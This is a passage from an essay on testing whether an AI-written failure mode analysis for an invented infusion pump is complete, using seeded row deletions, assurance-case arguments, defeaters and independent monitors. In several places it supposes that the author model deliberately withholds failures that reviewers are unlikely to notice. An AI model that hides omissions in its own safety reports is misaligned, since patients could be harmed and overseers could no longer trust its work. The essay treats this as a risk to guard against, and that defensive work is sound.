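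Some real omissions leave traces elsewhere in the table. The silent alarm has no row of its own, for example, but the battery row lists the alarm as a control. For some deletions, the company can imitate this by leaving one mention in another row. It should report the detection rate for those deletions separately, since a surviving mention can help a reviewer notice the gap or make the table look complete.

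Someone then has to decide which of the reviewers' comments match a deleted row. Farrag tested whether AI judges matched too generously by mixing in defects that nobody had planted, and the judges wrongly credited reviewers with finding 26 of 2,256. The company can run the same test with rows that were never in the table.

The test should also count wrong suggestions, because a reviewer who proposes 300 missing rows will match some of the deleted ones by luck. One large model that Chen and colleagues tested as a reviewer added an average of 5.46 wrong entries to each list. But a suggestion that doesn't match a deleted row may still be a real omission, so an engineer has to check it before counting it as wrong.

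After the test, the company restores the rows and keeps the shortened copies out of the pump's official records.

### Which rows to delete

An overall detection rate can hide large differences, so the company should choose rows that vary in severity and in how unusual the failure is. The 20 deletions from the first test, without the grid, might break down like this:

| Type of failure | Severity 8 or more: noticed / deleted | Severity below 8: noticed / deleted | Total |
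|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from other pumps | 4 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 6 / 10 |
| Specific to this design | 1 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 1 / 10 |

The reviewers noticed 60% of the familiar failures and 10% of the unusual ones. The 10% comes from only ten deletions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. But if the author model already lists most failures that are common in published material, its real omissions will be mostly unusual ones, and the 10% is still the more relevant figure. At that detection rate, a clean review lowers the chance of a serious gap only from 50% to 47%.

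### Failures that nobody thought of

Every deleted row describes a failure that somebody had already thought of, so other people can probably think of it too. The measured rate therefore probably overstates how often the review would notice missing failures that nobody on the project has imagined. Researchers often seed omissions because they don't know the real ones. In *Using Language Models for Enhancing the Completeness of Natural-language Requirements* (2023), the team withheld parts of 40 documents because it had no experts who could identify genuine gaps. *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) also uses seeded gaps in 40 documents.

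Besides the seeded designs, Farrag's study used 11 older ones, each with a real defect that its developers later corrected. The reviewer that saw only the document found four of these 11 defects, compared with 88% of the seeded defects that were visible in the document. Eleven cases are too few for a precise comparison, and the real defects may have been of a different kind, but one would expect a reviewer to find a smaller share of real defects than of seeded ones.

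The rate is even less reliable if the author model deliberately withheld failures whose absence reviewers are unlikely to notice, because a random deletion is just as likely to remove an obvious one. The company can make the test harder by asking a service technician to choose deletions that reviewers will probably miss, but the technician can choose only from failures already in the table.

A low detection rate is therefore more informative than a high one. Reviewers who notice only 35% of the failures somebody thought of are unlikely to do better with failures nobody on the project has considered, but they could still miss most of those even with a detection rate of 90%.

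The company can get closer to real omissions by using an old FMEA. If it once recalled a pump for a failure that its analysts had missed, the FMEA from before the recall has a known, real gap. New reviewers can check that version without being told about the recall. A company will have only a few such cases. The recall notice may also be in a language model's training data, so this works best with failures that the company never made public.

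## What an argument for completeness has to show

The company now has a grid, a second analysis, test results and a measured detection rate for its reviewers. Someone still has to explain how these justify using the pump. Safety engineers do this in an assurance case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start from one claim, such as "this pump is safe enough for adult wards", and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

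Engineers often split the safety claim by hazard. They show that each hazard on their list is under control and conclude that the pump is safe, but this doesn't follow if the list is missing a hazard. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, adds a claim that the listed hazards are the only ones. The conclusion then follows logically, and a sceptic knows which claim to challenge. The evidence for the added claim has to cover the method of hazard analysis, how diligently people applied it and how well it has worked before.

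In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the added claim a side-claim. It has to establish that the analysts identified every hazard and considered the hazards both singly and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that diligent use of a well-accepted method might be enough evidence. That standard is too weak for a machine-written FMEA, because the model that wrote it can follow the method exactly and still stop early or withhold rows.

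A complete list isn't enough either. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also asks for evidence that the claim "distributes" over the parts, meaning that the whole is safe if each part is. The pump's motor and alarm can each pass their own analysis and still fail together, because they share a battery.

### When the search can stop

Nobody can prove that a list of real-world failures is complete, so Rushby uses a standard from the theory of knowledge. The people making the case must have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the verdict. Philosophers call a belief that meets this standard indefeasible. Rushby explains why the standard is needed with Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She is right only by luck, and an FMEA could be complete by luck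 too, if the model that wrote it copied a standard list and the pump happened to have no unusual failures.

The standard is demanding, but an omission defeats the case only if learning of it would change the decision, as it would for the silent alarm but not for scratches on the casing. The company can therefore aim to show that no failure mode missing from the analysis would change the decision to use this pump on adult wards, which is a narrower claim than full completeness.

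A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the case might be wrong. For example, "The motor and the alarm share a battery" is a defeater for the claim that the alarm protects a patient when the infusion stops. Somebody investigates it and either refutes it, changes the pump or the argument to deal with it, or accepts it as a doubt too small to matter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, in the same framework, every claim above the challenged one, including the top one, counts as unsupported until the defeater is resolved.

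The company could also appoint a team to argue the opposite case, that the FMEA omits a severe failure. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a countercase. The team needs only one good defeater to win, which gives it a reason to look for the worst omission and ignore trivial ones.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation for reporting progress on defeaters, in which 18|20 means that the team has resolved 18 of the 20 it identified. As with a checklist, a perfect score proves little about completeness, because a team that stopped looking after finding five defeaters could report 5|5.

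### How much the evidence is worth

A filled grid is evidence only that somebody wrote something in every cell, but the company wants to conclude that no important failure is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby make this distinction between "something measured" and "something useful", and illustrate it with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning bombers and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 around the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, because planes hit in the engines hadn't come back to be counted.

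To weigh evidence E for a claim C, they recommend comparing how likely E would be if C were true and if it were false. One measure, which I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is

weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Here C is the claim that no serious row is missing, and E is a review that reports nothing missing. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the ratio is 1 divided by the share of deleted rows they overlooked. In the invented deletion test, the ratio is about 1.5 for reviewers without a grid and 4 for those with one. It is only 1.1 when reviewers without a grid look for failures specific to this design.

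Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, would put the argument for completeness in a separate confidence argument. The main argument then covers only how the design controls each hazard, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to believe it. These must show that there are grounds for each step, that someone has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are small enough to tolerate. Their example is an insulin pump with five listed hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. They note that one missing hazard could invalidate the safety claim, so the list needs its own confidence argument. However, they work through a confidence argument in detail only for the design documents.

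Rushby objects that a separate confidence argument makes up for steps that should have been logically tight. Rushby's arrangement seems safer for completeness claims. If "these are the only hazards" is a premise of the main argument, the main conclusion loses its support if that premise is false. If the confidence argument is separate, a manager could approve the main argument without reading it. But a company that uses the Hawkins format can get the same protection by repeating the completeness claim in its main argument.

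Some teams also calculate a confidence score. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, confidence in a claim is the confidence its parts provide multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. Suppose the pump company is 95% sure that it has controlled the listed failures and 60% sure that nothing important is missing. Its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. Better controls for the listed failures could raise the 95% to 99%, which would bring the total only to 59%. Raising the 60% to 80% would bring it to 76%. (All these percentages are invented.)

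Other formulas for calculating confidence can hide doubt about whether the hazard list is complete. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them for NASA and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. In one example, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Before relying on a score, a reviewer can make the same change and check whether the score falls sharply, as it should.

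### The argument for the pump

The claim that no missing failure mode would change the decision needs six premises.

| Premise | What can support it | Review step that feeds it | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list has every part and function | Measurement for parts, judgement for functions | Taking a prototype apart, building the grid | A function nobody wrote down |
| The deviation words cover every way a function can go wrong | Logic, for the function as described | Setting limits for each function, checking with guide words | A description that leaves out something the patient needs |
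| Somebody has judged every cell correctly | Judgement, with measurement as a check | Second analysis, questioning, fault injection, deletion test | A filled cell that hides a second failure |
| Combinations left out are rare or mild enough | Measurement of failure rates, judgement about shared causes | List of shared items, fault trees | A shared cause, or a fault that stays hidden |
| Use stays within the stated limits | Judgement at first, measurement once hospitals use the pump | Watching a ward, reading incident reports | Staff who have good reasons to ignore the limits |
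| The evidence doesn't rest on the author model alone | Judgement, from records of who produced what | Outside analysts, tests on a prototype | Outsiders who worked from the author model's material |

A list of parts is easier to check for completeness than a list of functions. A technician can check the parts list in a day by comparing it with a dismantled pump. But the pressure sensor had a second function after a syringe change, which became apparent only when somebody delayed its signal. Each function found this way is also evidence that the list of functions may lack others.

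Logic can settle the premise about deviation words if the function has a measurable output and stated limits. Suppose the pump must keep the flow between a lower limit L and an upper limit U whenever an infusion is running, and at zero otherwise. During an infusion, the flow is below L, above U or within the limits. At any other time, it is either zero or not. Every violation is therefore "too little", "too much" or "unwanted". "Absent" and "intermittent" are useful reminders, but logically both are kinds of "too little".

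This proof is only as good as the description. If the limits apply to the average flow over an hour, a plunger that sticks for ten minutes and then jumps forward may not violate them. Air in the line could also meet the description, which specifies how much should flow but not what. Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues divide their insulin pump's doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient didn't. That division is exhaustive by definition, but they still want evidence that the definitions are suitable, since it may be unclear which group includes a dose triggered by an attack over Bluetooth.

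The cells depend most on people's judgement, and the pump has 160 of them. If a reviewer judged each cell correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.99^160, or about 20%. The company therefore can't realistically claim that every cell is right, but it can claim that at least two people with different backgrounds have judged every cell that could lead to severe harm, and that tests have confirmed the judgements where tests are possible.

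An argument that covers combinations needs three parts even for two hazards, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a hazard might recur while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. The company then has to show that the combinations it leaves out are rare. How rare they are depends heavily on how long a fault can stay hidden.

Suppose the pump's motor stalls once in 10,000 hours and its loudspeaker fails independently once in 100,000 (both rates are invented). If a self-test checks the loudspeaker every 24 hours of running, a failure goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. The loudspeaker is then out of action 0.012% of the time, and the motor stalls with no audible alarm about once in 80 million hours. If the loudspeaker is checked only at the yearly service (every 2,000 hours of running), it is out of action about 1% of the time,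 and a silent stall happens about once in a million hours. A reviewer who sees "unlikely combination" in the table should therefore ask when anyone would notice the first fault.

Limits on use are hard to enforce. If the manual restricts the pump to the bedside, a porter who has to move a patient and has no other pump available may take it into the lift anyway. In the insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues support the claim that patients don't tamper with their pumps partly by noting that nobody has reported tampering. The lack of reports is weak evidence if the product is already in use, and it isn't evidence if the product is new.

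The last premise affects all the others. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a weakness. Suppose one review leaves a 10% doubt and another leaves 5%. If the reviews are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%. If the better review already covers everything the other does, the combined doubt stays at 5%. A practical check is to cross out everything the author model wrote, including the parts list, the simulation and any explanation it gave to the second analyst, and see which premises still have support. On the invented project, the dismantled prototype and the test with a flat battery would still count as support, but a clean result from the author model's own simulation would not.

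### Allowing for failures nobody has found

Even a good argument for completeness leaves some chance that the analysis is missing a severe failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to uncertainty in risk assessment, NUREG-1855, calls this completeness uncertainty and separates what analysts knowingly left out from what nobody has thought of. Analysts can put an upper bound on the risk from known omissions with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. They can't do this for unknown ones, so regulators rely on safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring of the plant in operation.

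Under the Commission's related guidance, a change to a plant counts as very small if it raises the estimated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor per year. A single overlooked accident sequence could easily add more than that, which is why regulators don't rely on the calculation alone.

NASA's safety specialists recommend leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the limit for "unknown and underappreciated" risks. The space shuttle is their clearest example. When NASA analysts later recalculated the risk of its first flights, using what the programme had since learned, they got roughly a one in ten chance of losing the crew. By the end of the programme, the risk had fallen to about one in 90. Some managers had once estimated it at one in 100,000. New designs should have the largest margins, and that would include an AI-designed pump.

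Now suppose the hospital's target for the pump is at most one severe failure in 1,000,000 hours of use. The failures in the FMEA add up to one in 10,000,000, which is ten times better than the target. But the table lacks two severe failures, each of which happens once in 100,000 hours. Together they happen 20 times in a million hours and exceed the target twentyfold. A thousand pumps that each run 2,000 hours a year would have about 40 severe failures a year from these two causes, where the target allows two. (All of these figures are invented.)

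A margin wouldn't have helped here. If the company had multiplied the listed risk by nine, roughly the change in the shuttle's figures, it would have got 0.9 failures in a million hours, and the pump would still have passed. Multiplying the listed risk also makes the allowance for missing rows smaller when the author model leaves out more of them. It's better to base the allowance on something outside the table, such as how often similar new pumps had severe failures that their analysts had missed.

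The company could also use its reviewers' detection rate. In the invented example, there was still a 20% chance that a serious row was missing after a clean review with the grid. If such a failure would happen once in 100,000 hours, or 10 times in a million, the company should expect 0.20 × 10 = 2 severe failures in a million hours from this source, still twice the target. To get below the target, it would have to reduce the chance of an omission to about 9% or limit the harm some other way.

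### A safety case that passed review

The clearest warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot air duct. The plane had flown with this weakness for decades.

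The safety case that BAE Systems had recently prepared for the Nimrod was the best chance to catch the problem. It listed a fire at the duct as a hazard. But when the company handed over the work, 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the duct fire was among them. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read the reports, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the case.

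Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe tend to treat its safety case as paperwork. Hawkins and colleagues cite the review as evidence of problems with safety cases more generally.

The Nimrod's hazard list included the fatal hazard, so a reviewer who looked only for missing entries would have been satisfied. The failure was in the equivalent of the pump argument's premise about judging each cell. The 38 cells that the grid left for analysis are the same kind of gap until somebody finishes analysing them, and the case should state that number on its first page. The Nimrod review also shows that an independent organisation adds nothing if it doesn't read the analysis.

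### The objection that no human analysis meets this standard

Engineers could fairly complain that these demands are impossible to meet. The two English hospital teams missed a lot too, and hospitals routinely rely on analyses like theirs. If a company would accept an FMEA from such a team, it seems unfair to reject a better one because a machine wrote it.

Human teams don't meet the standard either, as the objection says, but where people rely on human analyses of dangerous systems, they usually have other protection. Rushby describes the protections in commercial aviation. For the most critical aircraft software, the guidelines set 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers have to check 33 of them. Airlines report incidents, investigators look into them, and the regulator orders corrections. In January 2013, the regulator grounded the Boeing 787 over battery problems. Trust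 also builds gradually, because the first few aircraft of a new type provide experience before hundreds are flying.

When the same AI model designs a pump and writes its FMEA, the pump starts without most of this. The model isn't an independent check on its own design. The pump has no field history, and one version of the model's track record may not apply to the next. Nobody can discipline the model or take away its licence, so a named person at the company has to answer for omissions in the FMEA. That person may understand the design less well than the engineers who used to sign such documents.

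These are reasons to ask for more evidence, not to ban machine-written FMEAs. A company can get independent review by hiring outside analysts, and over some years it could build a track record for one model on one kind of product. Human-written analyses can also be incomplete. The 737 MAX's safety assessment left out the warnings that confused the pilots, despite independent checks and a regulator. When the team that created a new design also writes its FMEA, with no outside review, that FMEA deserves nearly as much suspicion as a machine-written one.

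### Accept, restrict, protect or refuse

Hawkins and colleagues list four responses to a remaining gap in the evidence: change the design, change how people use the system, change the argument or gather more evidence. These give the person deciding about the pump four options.

The FMEA can be accepted for general use only if all six premises have support from outside the author model and no open defeater could change the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby allow doubts to remain if they fall below a threshold of concern and their number stays manageable, so ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not. But judging a doubt to be small requires knowing the worst it could lead to. Nobody knows that for an unknown failure, so this rule can't justify accepting one unless something in the design or the way people use the pump limits the harm.

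Restricting use can provide such a limit. The hospital might use the pump only for drugs where a missed hour or a small surplus does no lasting harm, with a nurse nearby. This restriction is better than one based on a known cause, such as keeping the pump out of lifts, because it also reduces the harm from failures nobody has identified.

Restricted use also builds up a record, but slowly. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n without failure. To support that prediction for another million hours, 100 pumps would have to run continuously for about 14 months. If people were already 95% confident that the pump had no critical faults, a record of n hours could support a prediction for about ten times as long, and those pumps would need only six weeks. A company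 that is only 60% sure that the analysis left nothing out can't rely on six weeks of running.

Protection that works whatever the cause is often the best use of the money. For the pump, it could be a small flow meter on the outlet, with its own battery, its own alarm and a clamp that closes the line. It would respond to the silent alarm, the lagging sensor and the jerky plunger without anyone having predicted them, because all three show up as the wrong flow. Rushby cites a useful result for a simple monitor of this kind. If the main system fails on a given occasion with probability pA, and pB is the probability that the monitor has any fault at all, then

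P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two systems like this, because both may fail in the same difficult situation. Multiplying works here because a monitor without faults doesn't fail in any situation. In the invented case, listed and unlisted failures add up to about 20 in a million hours. To bring that down to one in a million hours, the company would have to be about 95% sure that the monitor is free of faults. That much confidence is more realistic for a flow meter and a clamp than for the whole pump, although the company also has to allow for the monitor's parts wearing out.

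The monitor won't detect the wrong drug, or the wrong rate if it reads the rate from the same screen. Stopping isn't always safe. Rushby gives the example of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot lost its airspeed readings and handed control to the pilots, who then stalled the plane. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion could die if the clamp closes and nobody comes. For such drugs, the monitor should sound an alarm for low flow, and the ward needs a second pump ready.

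Refusal is right if a failure could kill someone before anyone can react, no independent protection is practical, and the case for completeness still depends on the model that wrote the analysis. It is also right if the company won't show which cells are open or who produced the evidence.

The invented pump shouldn't go into general use yet, because 38 cells are open and a clean review leaves too high a chance of a serious omission. Once engineers have given the alarm its own power source and worked through the open cells that could lead to severe harm, a limited trial with the independent monitor would be defensible. The decision should be recorded in a sentencing statement, the term *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses for a statement of the reasons for putting a system into use. It should name the person who decided, the doubts that person accepted, and the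 events that would require the pumps to be withdrawn from the wards.
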